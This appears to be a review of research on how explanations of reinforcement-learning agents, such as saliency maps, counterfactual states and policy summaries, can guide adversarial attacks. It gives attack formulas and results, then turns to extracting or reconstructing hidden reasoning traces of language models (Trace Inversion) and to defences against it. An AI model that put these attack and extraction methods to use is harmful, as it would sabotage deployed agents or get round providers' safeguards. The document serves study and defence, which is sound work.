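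S = −(slope of the target action's value) × (total slope of the other actions' values)

Each slope is the combined effect of raising both readings. If the slope is 3 for the target action's value and −2 for the total value of the other actions, the pair scores 6. If both slopes have the same sign, the pair scores zero. The attack uses pairs because a single reading, such as health, tends to move every action's value in the same direction.

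The attack cut the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% and its average reward from 20 to 9.4 by altering one agent's readings. Controlling that agent directly was hardly more damaging. The agent with altered readings typically hid until its team was almost defeated, then walked towards the enemy and got killed.

Choosing which readings to change by saliency made the alterations much smaller. When the attack aimed for the action the victim itself valued least, changing every reading with the gradient sign method altered them by an average total of 20.4 and cut the reward by 8.4. Changing salient pairs of readings altered them by a total of 6.3 and cut the reward by 9.8. The choice of wrong action mattered less in this game, since the win rate fell to 3.4% even when the victim acted at random.

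These attackers calculated the slopes themselves from the victim's weights and observations, without any released explanation. They also needed a signed slope for every action and every reading, which is far more than a typical saliency map shows. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) presents the attack as an example of how explanations can be exploited, and warns about making explanation systems public. The experiment shows that saliency is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't measure the added risk of releasing it, because an attacker with the weights gains nothing from the release. Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the weights could estimate the slopes from queries or use a copied model.

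### Can an unreliable map mislead the attacker?

Saliency maps for agents are often a poor guide to what the agent has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents based on saliency maps, and found that only three had further experimental evidence.

The researchers then tested some claims of this kind by changing the game. Breakout agents are known for digging a tunnel through the bricks, and the tunnel often lights up on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent is aiming at it. But when the researchers moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel ended up. In Amidar, a maze game, they found no real link between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, although closer enemies had seemed to light up more. An attacker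 who trusted these readings of the maps might waste effort faking a tunnel or a nearby enemy.

But attackers need to know only which pixels change the agent's behaviour, not what it has learned, and a blur-based map comes close to showing which pixels those are. In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, although it has no bearing on how to play well. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it constant or replacing it with random numbers. Each change affected the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early. An attacker could have used the map to find this weakness.

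The map was much less useful for predicting how much a change would harm the agent. The four changes did different amounts of harm, but the saliency of the score stayed about the same, and the two were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27). An attacker would have had to try several changes to find an effective one. The Breakout result also suggests that a map of one frame may be wrong for another, so an old map is less reliable than a map of the frame under attack.

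### Counterfactual states

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, explain an agent's action using a counterfactual state, which they define as a minimally changed version of a state s in which the agent takes action a′ instead of a. In one example from the game Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it moves right when one enemy is removed from the picture.

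To make these pictures, the researchers search the agent's internal representation of the scene, in a compressed form z, for the point that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′))

The first term keeps the result close to the original scene z₀, and the second falls as action a′ becomes more likely. A generative network then draws the scene.

As with the income on the loan form, the change can be real or faked. Moving right may be the correct response if the enemy really is gone, but the same image is an adversarial observation if an attacker shows it to the agent while the enemy is still there. The explanation already gives the attacker both the change to make and the action that will follow.

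Counterfactual explanations and attacks sometimes change an agent's input in the same way. In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) generated a counterfactual for a Pong agent by adding a ball near its paddle, which changed the agent's move from down to up. Huang and colleagues' earlier attack had also added a fake ball in Pong.

SAFE-RL also uses a saliency map, calculated from the agent's weights, to decide where to edit. It penalises changes to parts of the frame with low saliency. In a test on a simulated motorway, this penalty reduced the share of changed pixels from 77% to 58%, and the edited scenes still produced the intended action.

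Samadi and colleagues' validity test comes close to an attack on an agent, though neither paper sets out to attack one. They gave the edited scenes to agents and counted how often the agents took the intended action. The agents did so 94% to 100% of the time in Pong and on the motorway, 46% to 57% in Space Invaders, and 39% to 43% in Ms Pacman. An attacker who used one of the Space Invaders or Ms Pacman scenes would therefore fail about half the time or more. The test covers single decisions and doesn't measure how much reward an agent would lose over a whole game.

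A real attack would face other problems. The explanation describes a moment that has already passed, so the attacker has to wait for a similar one or generate new pictures quickly. Many agents use the last four frames, so the attacker has to keep all four consistent. The edits are also large, covering more than half the pixels in Pong, while Qu and colleagues needed to change only a few. But the pictures are meant to look like real scenes, so a filter for strange noise might miss them.

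### Copying the policy from a summary

An attacker can also work indirectly, by training a copy of the agent on the states and actions in a policy summary. The attacker then prepares altered observations that fool the copy and uses them on the real agent.

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested the first step with two kinds of learner, although their aim was to help people understand agents. Imitation learning predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what rewards the agent seems to be pursuing and then plans how to get them, which requires a model of how the world responds to actions. The researchers chose the examples in each summary to suit one kind of learner. The table shows how often the learners predicted the agent's action in states outside the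 summary.

| Task and summary | States shown | Learner the summary was made for | Other learner | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment, for imitation | 12 | 89% | 44% | 25% |
| HIV treatment, for inverse learning | 12 | 91% | 76% | 25% |
| Grid navigation, for imitation | 24 | 63% | 20% | 20% |
| Grid navigation, for inverse learning | 24 | 91% | 24% | 20% |

Lage and colleagues chose these four summaries for a human study because they showed the benefit of a matching learner, so the contrast may be larger than usual. People did worse than the matching software, predicting 33% to 45% of actions correctly. Because matching helps, an attacker would want to know how the developer chose the examples. The tasks were also very small. The grid had only 81 squares, so 24 examples covered about 30% of it, while an Atari agent can see an enormous number of screens.

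The researchers didn't use their copies to build an attack. Evidence for the last step comes from Huang and colleagues, who prepared alterations on one Atari policy and used them on another trained separately for the same game. The alterations were less effective than ones made for the target itself, and less effective still if the two policies came from different training algorithms, but they still lowered scores significantly in most games. For alterations confined to a few pixels, switching algorithms made little difference in most cases.

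Those were skilled policies trained over thousands of games' worth of play, and a copy built from 24 examples might have quite different weaknesses even if it usually chose the same actions. Huang's attackers also didn't need a summary, because they had the game and could train their own policy. A summary would be more useful to someone who has no simulator and can't watch the agent, since anyone who can watch it will soon collect more than 24 examples.

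## Can policy summaries show an attacker when to strike?

An attacker who interferes with an agent at every step is likely to get caught and wastes most of their effort. In Pong, for example, it hardly matters where the agent moves its paddle while the ball is flying towards the opponent. Interfering at a few well-chosen steps can do as much damage, so the attacker needs to know which steps matter. Policy summaries such as HIGHLIGHTS pick out these steps to show people how the agent handles them.

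### Nearly the same formula

HIGHLIGHTS chooses the states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. Suppose an agent has two possible actions in each of three states:

| State | Value of the best action | Value of the worst action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 1 |

An attacker can force the agent to take its worst action once. If the attacker picks a state at random, the agent loses 3.5 in value on average. A summary limited to one state would show state B, where the agent would lose 9 from the same interference. These figures assume that the values are accurate and that the agent resumes its policy afterwards.

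Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed an attack that chooses its moments in almost the same way. The attacker calculates how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s) = maxₐ π(s, a) − minₐ π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The attacker strikes whenever c reaches a chosen threshold. If an agent calculates values instead of probabilities, the attacker first converts each value Q into a probability proportional to e^Q. For the three states above, c is 0.24, almost 1 and 0.46. This ranks the states in the same order as HIGHLIGHTS, and a threshold of 0.9 would select only state B.

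With more than two actions, the two rules can rank states differently. In a state where three actions are worth 10 and a fourth is worth 0, the HIGHLIGHTS score is 10, but c is only 0.33 because the agent has no preference among the three good actions. In a state where one action is worth 3 and the other three are worth 0, the HIGHLIGHTS score is 3 and c is 0.83. An attacker who can force any action would do more damage in the first state, so HIGHLIGHTS would be the better guide.

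Amir and Amir warn that their score may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. This is a problem for people trying to understand the agent, but not for an attacker who can force that action. They also warn that a poorly trained agent may misjudge which states matter. That would mislead an attacker too.

A summary doesn't usually include the values. In Amir and Amir's experiments with a Pacman game, each summary consisted of five clips of 40 states, and each clip continued for ten states after the important one. An attacker who knew these settings could find the important state in each clip, such as when a ghost was very close or when Pacman could eat one. The attacker would then have to recognise similar states in a new game. Lin and colleagues' attacker didn't have this problem, because it calculated c at every step from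 the agent's own outputs. Their experiments therefore show that this kind of timing works, but not that someone could get the timing from a published summary.

### Attacking a quarter of the steps, or just one

Lin and colleagues tested their attack on five Atari games. At each chosen step, the attacker altered the image the agent saw so that the agent would pick the action it ranked lowest. In one game of Pong, an alteration at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, while an alteration at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the agent's reward as much as attacking all of them.

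They also designed an attack that steers an agent towards a state the attacker chooses. The attacker trains a model to predict future frames of the game, uses it to plan a sequence of actions, and alters the agent's view at each step to make it follow the plan. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets up to about 40 steps away. It worked less well in the other two, where many randomly moving enemies made future frames harder to predict. A policy graph also describes which situation is likely to come next, but only when the agent follows its own policy, so it would give this attacker only part of the information needed.

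Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of attacked steps further by looking ahead. In their critical point attack, the attacker trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker compares the state the agent would reach if left alone, s, with the state it would reach after a particular wrong action or sequence of actions, s′:

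damage = |T(s′) − T(s)|

The attacker has to define T, the measure of danger, separately for each task. For a car in the racing simulator TORCS, T is the distance from the centre of the road. The attacker tries 200 steering angles, predicts where each would put the car three steps later, and attacks only if the predicted damage is above a threshold.

The table shows how many steps each attack needed for a similar loss of reward.

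| Task | Critical point attack | Lin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 steps | 6 steps (9% of the total) |
| Breakout | 2 steps | 5 steps (4.5%) |
| TORCS | 1 step | About 80 steps (20%) |

In Pong and Breakout, two wrong moves were enough to make the paddle miss the ball. In TORCS, turning the wheel the wrong way in just one of about 400 steps usually made the car crash or lose control.

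The TORCS test also showed a weakness in timing an attack by the agent's preferences. Lin and colleagues' rule tended to trigger attacks on a straight stretch of road, where the agent had a strong preference because it could earn a lot of reward, but these steps weren't critical. The critical point attack came near a corner, when the car was less stable. A summary based on the agent's values might likewise show an attacker the wrong part of the track.

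The critical point attack needs much more preparation, though. Sun and colleagues trained their prediction models on about 20 million frames from the agents' own training, and the attacker also needs the agent's policy in order to predict the agent's next actions.

### Scoring steps by their effect on the result

Some explanation methods score each time step by how much it affects the final result, and researchers have used these scores directly in attacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), needed only recordings of an agent's states, actions and rewards. EDGE trains a model to predict the final reward from a recorded game. A neural network first turns the game into a list of numbers, one per time step. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then adjusts these numbers to account for similarities between steps and between games. The last stage is a weighted sum:

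predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

Here f₁ is the number for the first step, and the weight w₁ gives that step's importance. For games that end in a win or a loss, EDGE uses a similar formula to predict the outcome.

To attack an agent, Guo and colleagues used EDGE to find the 30 most important steps across 2,000 games the agent had won. In 500 new games, they forced the agent to act randomly at those steps. Its win rate fell by 65.5 percentage points in Pong, 35.1 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated runner has to get past a blocker, and 43.5 points in Kick-And-Defend. The best of four other explanation methods produced falls of 30.3, 33.9 and 41.2 points, so EDGE had a large advantage only in Pong.

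This attack uses old games to time its strikes, so it depends on new games unfolding in much the same way. Cheng and colleagues note in their survey that methods based on recorded games can't reliably judge states missing from the recordings.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, instead experimented on the agent as it played. They trained a second network, the mask, to either let the agent act normally at each step or replace its action with a random one. The mask is trained to replace as many actions as possible without changing the agent's expected total reward, so the steps where it learns to leave the agent alone are the important ones. In Pong, for example, it left the agent alone when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle. Across ten games, the agent's total reward with the mask differed from its normal reward by 5.2% on average. Training the mask doesn't require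 the agent's weights or values, but it requires observing the agent, querying its policy and overriding its actions many times.

Cheng and colleagues then used StateMask and three other methods to choose 10% of the steps in each game, and attacked the agent at those steps the way Guo and colleagues had. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell.

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | LazyMDP | Value-max |
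|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 36.2 | 0.4 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 14.8 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 29.9 | 0.3 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 |

Value-max selects the states where the agent expects the most reward. Cheng and colleagues attribute it partly to HIGHLIGHTS, but HIGHLIGHTS selects states by the difference in value between the best and worst actions. Value-max's failure in Pong therefore isn't evidence that a HIGHLIGHTS summary would be useless to an attacker. LazyMDP is closer to HIGHLIGHTS because it uses the difference between the best action's value and the average value of the agent's actions. LazyMDP was moderately to highly effective in every game.

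The results also show that forcing random actions isn't enough to do serious damage. In Pong, the attack guided by Value-max interfered with as many steps as the one guided by StateMask, yet the agent won almost as often as before.

### Do more faithful explanations make stronger attacks?

In both papers, the method with the most faithful explanations also produced the strongest attack in every game reported. This is partly because of how the researchers measured faithfulness. They replayed a game up to the steps an explanation ranked as most important, made the agent act randomly during those steps, and recorded how much the final reward changed. A good score on this test already shows that interfering at the chosen steps changes the result. Guo and colleagues point out that the test replays the games the method explained, while the attack has to work in new ones.

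Below first place, the ranking changed from game to game. In the StateMask comparison, EDGE came second in Pong and Connect 4 and last in the other three games. StateMask's lead was small in some games. In StarCraft II, its average was 5.7 points better than Value-max's, but the results of both methods varied by about that much between runs.

The results for EDGE also differ between the two papers. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, Guo and colleagues reported a fall of 35.1 points, while Cheng and colleagues reported a fall of only 2.6. The two teams attacked different numbers of steps and may have trained different agents, but the gap suggests that these attacks are sensitive to the set-up. In Pong, their results were within three points of each other.

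Developers can use the same scores to repair an agent. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games, tried random actions at the five most critical consecutive steps, and stored the actions that led to wins in a table for the agent to consult. This raised the win rate by 1.2 to 2.9 points. Cheng and colleagues retrained agents from the critical steps onwards and gained 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games they report in detail. Both gains are small compared with the damage the attacks caused, although an agent that already wins most of its games has little room to improve.

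EDGE was much more useful against one opponent. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a blocker had learned to beat the runner by falling over, which confused the runner and made it fall too. EDGE showed that the runner lost when it paid too much attention to these falls. Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at those moments, and the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points.

### Which member of a team to attack

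When several agents work together, an attacker also has to decide which one to target. Chen, Wang and colleagues extended the idea behind StateMask to teams in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025). Their method, EMAI, trains one mask for each agent. Together, the masks learn which agents can act randomly at a given moment without changing the team's reward. An agent that is rarely masked is important at that moment.

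In a StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, EMAI picked out the units on the flanks, which were spreading out to surround the enemy. During a counterattack in a football game, it picked out the player carrying the ball, then the one running to receive the pass, and then the one who took the shot.

The attack added noise to the observations of whichever agent was most important at each step. The table shows how much this reduced the team's reward in three of the seven tasks.

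| Task | EMAI | Three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 27 units against 30 | 1.41 | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Football counterattack | 4.45 | 3.16 to 3.45 |
| Moving to separate landmarks | 23.57 | 17.54 to 18.14 |

EMAI also produced the strongest attack in the other four tasks. Its advantage was largest in the StarCraft battles, and in the one with 27 units some of the other methods were no better than random at finding important units. But Chen and colleagues report only the change in reward, which shows which method was best for an attacker but not how badly the teams played. The attack also interfered at every step, so it tested the choice of target but not the timing.

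### A policy graph that shows risk

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of an attack based on a policy summary in *xSRL*. They used a policy graph to find an agent's weak points, attacked the agent there and then repaired it. They tested this in two simulated tasks and give their main results for one, Navigation 2, in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or boundaries.

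The graph builds on an earlier kind of policy graph called CAPS, which describes each group of similar states in English, using terms that the user supplies. xSRL adds two numbers to each group, one for the reward the agent can expect and one for the risk it faces. The risk is

Q_risk(s, a) = expected total of γᵏ × c, over each future step k

where c is the cost of breaking a safety rule, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later costs. If a collision costs 1 and γ is 0.9, an action that is certain to cause a collision two steps later has a risk of 0.81. If the collision happens only half the time, the risk is about 0.41. Shefin and colleagues train separate networks to estimate the reward and risk from the agent's behaviour, without looking inside the agent.

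In xSRL, a state is critical if the risk of an action the agent takes there is above a threshold. HIGHLIGHTS instead selects states where the choice of action matters, so a state in which every action is equally dangerous would be critical in xSRL but score zero in HIGHLIGHTS.

For the attack, the researchers recorded 500 episodes, built the graph and identified the highest-risk states. They then ran another 500 episodes and forced the agent to take harmful actions in some of those states. A separate policy, trained to cause safety violations, chose the harmful actions. Two of the researchers had helped develop that policy in earlier work.

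Shefin and colleagues state in their introduction that the attack reduced the agent's safety by about 72% at a 50% attack rate. Safety here means the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely. Their description of the attack experiment lists rates of 0%, 25%, 75% and 100%, but not 50%. They used a 50% attack when testing the graph's accuracy, but they don't say which experiment produced the 72% figure. It is also unclear whether safety fell by 72 percentage points or by 72% of its original level.

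The attack rate is the share of states attacked within the high-risk groups, so a 50% rate doesn't mean interfering at half of all steps. The rate is therefore hard to compare with the 25% in Lin and colleagues' attack, which was a share of the whole game. Shefin and colleagues also didn't compare their attack with one that forced the same number of harmful actions at random moments, so some of the damage may have come from the harmful policy and not from the information in the graph.

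The graph was not very accurate. It correctly predicted 63.4% of the unattacked agent's actions, and its risk estimates for that agent had a normalised error of 44.5%. Shefin and colleagues say in their introduction that the error in risk was below 33.5%, but this was true of only one of the five agents they tested, and the errors for the others ranged from 43.1% to 62.8%. If the graph did help the attack, the attack needed only a rough idea of where the dangerous areas were.

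### The repair and the user study

To repair the agent, Shefin and colleagues added a shield that checks the risk of each action. If the risk is above a threshold, the shield replaces the action with one from a separate safety policy. The original agent needs no retraining. They tried safety policies from two earlier methods, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, and also tested SQRL, which trains a single policy for both the task and safety. The attack did the most damage to the unprotected agent and the least to the one with the AdvExRL safety policy.

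This test favoured AdvExRL because the attack used a harmful policy from the same earlier work, which trained its safety policy to behave as differently as possible from a harmful one. A different attacker might be harder to stop. The shield also has to check actions after the attacker has had a chance to change them, because it would be useless if the attacker could override its choice.

The user study tested whether the explanations helped people understand the agents. Its 270 participants were split into nine groups of 30, and each group saw one of the three repaired agents with one of three explanations: only the reward and risk values at the riskiest moments, only the CAPS graph, or the full xSRL graph. After watching videos of the agent, participants answered questions about what it would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

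| Explanation | Correct answers, attacked agent without a repair | Correct answers, repaired agent |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph and values (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding the values to the graph made no difference to people's understanding of the unrepaired agent. It improved their answers about the repaired agents by 3.7 percentage points, but this figure is uncertain. The paper gives an average of 73.7% for the graph alone, while its separate results for each repaired agent average 64.5%. If the separate results are correct, the improvement was about 13 points.

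Participants also tried to identify the safer of two agents. With xSRL, 70% to 90% chose correctly, depending on the repair, compared with 80% to 90% with the graph alone. So the risk values, which the attackers used to choose their targets, didn't clearly help people with this task.

### What the attackers could already do

The attackers in the EDGE, StateMask and xSRL experiments forced the agent's actions. Someone with that much control over a car could crash it without an explanation of its decisions, and having one would only help them time the attack so they could interfere less. An attacker who can alter only what the agent sees has a harder job, because the agent still chooses the action.

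Lin et al. and Sun et al. studied this second kind of attacker, but their attackers also had a lot of access. Both altered the agent's observations using Carlini and Wagner's method, which normally requires the network's weights. An attacker with the weights can calculate the agent's preferences at every step, so it doesn't need a summary to find the important steps.

An attacker can also learn the timing by trial and error. Yu, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to decide at each step whether to interfere. The attacker tries to minimise

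expected reward of the agent + λ × number of attacks

where λ is a penalty for each attack. A higher λ makes the attacker strike less often. The attacker doesn't need any explanation or human knowledge of the game, and Yu and colleagues can combine it with methods of altering observations that don't require the agent's weights. On five Atari games, it found steps that reduced the agent's reward more effectively than the steps chosen by Lin and colleagues' rule. Sun and colleagues had earlier trained an attacker in a similar way, and it needed only three steps in Pong and Breakout.

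An example from Yu and colleagues shows why a learned attacker can do better than one that relies on value gaps. An agent chooses between left and right three times, and the attacker can reverse two of those choices. The agent values left and right equally at the first choice, so the gap is zero and an attacker relying on gaps ignores it. That attacker reverses the second and third choices instead, which leaves the agent with a reward of −1. But going right at the first choice leads to a part of the game where one later mistake reduces the reward far more, so an attacker who reverses the first and third choices leaves the agent with −10.

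The agent's values in this example are perfectly accurate, but the rule fails because each value assumes the agent will play well from then on, which isn't true if the attacker plans to strike again. HIGHLIGHTS scores rely on the same assumption, so a summary could leave out the moment when a series of attacks should begin. Yu and colleagues' attacker has to play many games against the agent to find that moment, and this is much easier in a simulator than with a car on a public road.

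## Do the visible reasoning steps of language models carry the same risk?

A language model's reasoning trace consists of the steps it writes before its answer. Users can read it to check how the model reached the answer, and a rival company can train its own model on the same text. The trace is useful for training because it is a worked example of the task, though unlike a gradient, it doesn't reveal the model's weights.

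### How a student model learns from a trace

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Suppose the teacher is asked for 17 × 24. A student that sees only the answer, 408, has one result to imitate. If it also sees the reasoning steps, 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can learn a method that also works for 17 × 26.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, give the usual training formula, in which the student minimises

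loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the teacher's trace and answer. The student gives each token a probability p based on the question and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's next token.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much a student model gains from training on a teacher model's traces as well as its answers. The teacher was DeepSeek's R1, which shows its full traces, and the main student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Before any extra training, the student scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. Training it on R1's answers to 10,000 questions lowered the score to 21.6%, while training it on the answers and traces raised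 it to 43.7%. But a second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got worse at a coding test even when trained on the real traces.

### What the providers show

R1's users can read everything it writes, but most commercial providers release less. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that Google typically summarises the traces of its Gemini models before users see them. OpenAI withholds what it calls protected reasoning, defined in its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* as the model's internal record for working through a task. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's interface also typically returns a short summary with the answer. They found that a typical summary from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was about a quarter as long as the hidden trace, whose length they worked out from the number of billed reasoning tokens that OpenAI reports.

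The companies give different reasons. Google treats distillation as theft of intellectual property and says it doesn't typically put ordinary users at risk. OpenAI says extracted reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities and can reveal information withheld from the final answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that rivals release distilled models without adequate safeguards for their abilities, making the models dangerous in biology and cybersecurity. As an example, it says the Chinese developer Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

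### What the companies say happened

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account cap would have to be low to stop such a campaign.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
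|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |

Reasoning traces were only part of what these developers wanted. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase, and that DeepSeek had Claude write step-by-step reasoning for use as training data. But Anthropic doesn't list traces among the targets of MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic. A rival can learn a good deal about coding from the code itself, without seeing the reasoning behind it.

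Google described a campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain Gemini's full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected that reasoning. It attributes such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world.

In a February memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the work of US laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The News. In September, OpenAI said that it had disrupted a separate campaign to extract protected reasoning, which it had traced back to early July. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or reached stored conversations.

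All of these are companies' accounts of people trying to copy their products, and Anthropic uses its account to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic does explain that it based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. But neither its February account nor Google's measures how much a rival's model improved, so they are better evidence that people tried to copy the models than that the copying worked.

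Anthropic and OpenAI report that traces have since become much harder to extract. Anthropic said in October that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but adds that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, on an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

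### Reconstructing a trace from the answer

These safeguards keep the original trace from leaking, but Zhang and colleagues showed that a rival does not always need it. Their method, Trace Inversion, trains a model to write a plausible trace for an answer from someone else's model.

The attacker first collects questions, traces and answers from an open model that shows its reasoning, and has another model summarise each trace. The attacker then trains an "inversion model" to write the full trace from the question, summary and answer. Next, the attacker sends the target new questions, feeds its answers and summaries to the inversion model, and trains a student model on the resulting traces. A separate version works from answers alone.

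The table shows the Qwen student's accuracy on JEEBench. The weak open model, a much smaller relative of R1, scores 32.6% on this test, compared with 87.1% for R1 and 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini.

| Student's training material | Target: R1 | Target: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Target's answers | 21.6% | 27.6% |
| Target's answers and summaries | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| Weak open model's own traces | 19.7% | 19.7% |
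| Reconstructed traces, inversion model trained on the weak model | 36.3% | 31.6% |
| The same, without summaries | 29.7% | Not reported |
| Reconstructed traces, inversion model trained on R1 | 37.1% | 43.7% |
| R1's own traces | 43.7% | 43.7% |

In the R1 column, where the target is far better than the attacker's open model, hiding the trace would have cut the attacker's gain by about half. R1's real traces raised the student's score by 15.4 points, and the reconstructed ones raised it by 8.0. Hiding the summary as well would have left a gain of only 1.4 points. The Llama student did about as well with reconstructed traces as with real ones when the attacker had summaries, but gained nothing when the attacker had only answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack still works without summaries, but their baseline is training on answers alone, which made the Qwen student worse.

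The best reconstructed traces from the GPT-5.4 mini experiments brought the Qwen student to 43.7%, but so did R1's own traces, which anyone can collect without querying OpenAI's model. This makes the results less worrying for OpenAI. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reconstructed traces helped the Qwen student slightly more than R1's traces (76.0% against 72.2%), while the Llama student did better with R1's. Neither student got better at coding. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to matter most when the target is much stronger than any model with visible traces.

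Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, although the attacker also has to pay to train the inversion model and the student. The Qwen student's score on MATH-500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000.

### Rewriting traces so that students learn less

Some researchers have tried to let users keep a detailed trace while making it poor training data. Ding and colleagues' method, PART, rewrites the trace in two steps.

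The first step removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words carry little information for a reader but have a large effect on training, because a student learns most from tokens it didn't expect. If the student gives the correct token a probability of p_y, the squared size of the training signal at the student's output is

Σᵢ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y

where the sum covers every token the student could have chosen. With only two possible tokens, the result is 0.02 when p_y is 0.9 and 1.62 when p_y is 0.1, which is 81 times as large. Ding and colleagues found that students kept giving self-talk low probabilities throughout training.

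The second step moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the working that supports it. People can follow this order easily, as they do when a textbook states a theorem before its proof. But a language model writes one token at a time and often needs the working to reach the conclusion, so a student model trained on the new order learns to state results before it has worked them out.

The table shows the students' scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and their average over four tests of mathematics, coding and science.

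| Student | AIME, original traces | AIME, rewritten traces | Average, original | Average, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.04 | 12.29 | 46.01 | 35.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.75 | 25.83 | 60.80 | 49.76 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.17 | 46.88 | 69.76 | 63.65 |

The largest student lost the least on average, so PART may protect less well against companies that can train far larger ones. For the smallest student in the table, PART may have removed most of the benefit of training on the traces in mathematics. Its MATH-500 score was 83.05% with original traces and 70.85% with rewritten ones. Zhang and colleagues measured 71.2% for the same model with no extra training, although the two teams' test settings differed. More data didn't make up the loss for another student, a 7B mathematics model, which scored lower after training on 114,000 rewritten traces than on 17,000 originals.

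PART rewrites reasoning traces with a small model, which adds about 4% to the computation. In a survey with 31 responses, most participants judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. The survey didn't test whether people could still spot mistakes in the reasoning.

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, delete key sentences instead. Their method, TARS, uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes, to find "thought anchors", the few sentences that most influence the rest of a trace. Some parts of the network repeatedly attend to the same few sentences, and TARS scores each sentence by how much attention it gets from much later text. It then deletes sentences in a fixed order, starting with expressions of doubt, then plans and self-checks, but always keeps the problem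 statement and final answer.

The editing happens after the teacher has finished, so it doesn't change the teacher's answers. An earlier defence, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's choice of words as it writes. At its strongest setting, this defence cut the teacher's accuracy on mathematics problems from 54.7% to 40.2%.

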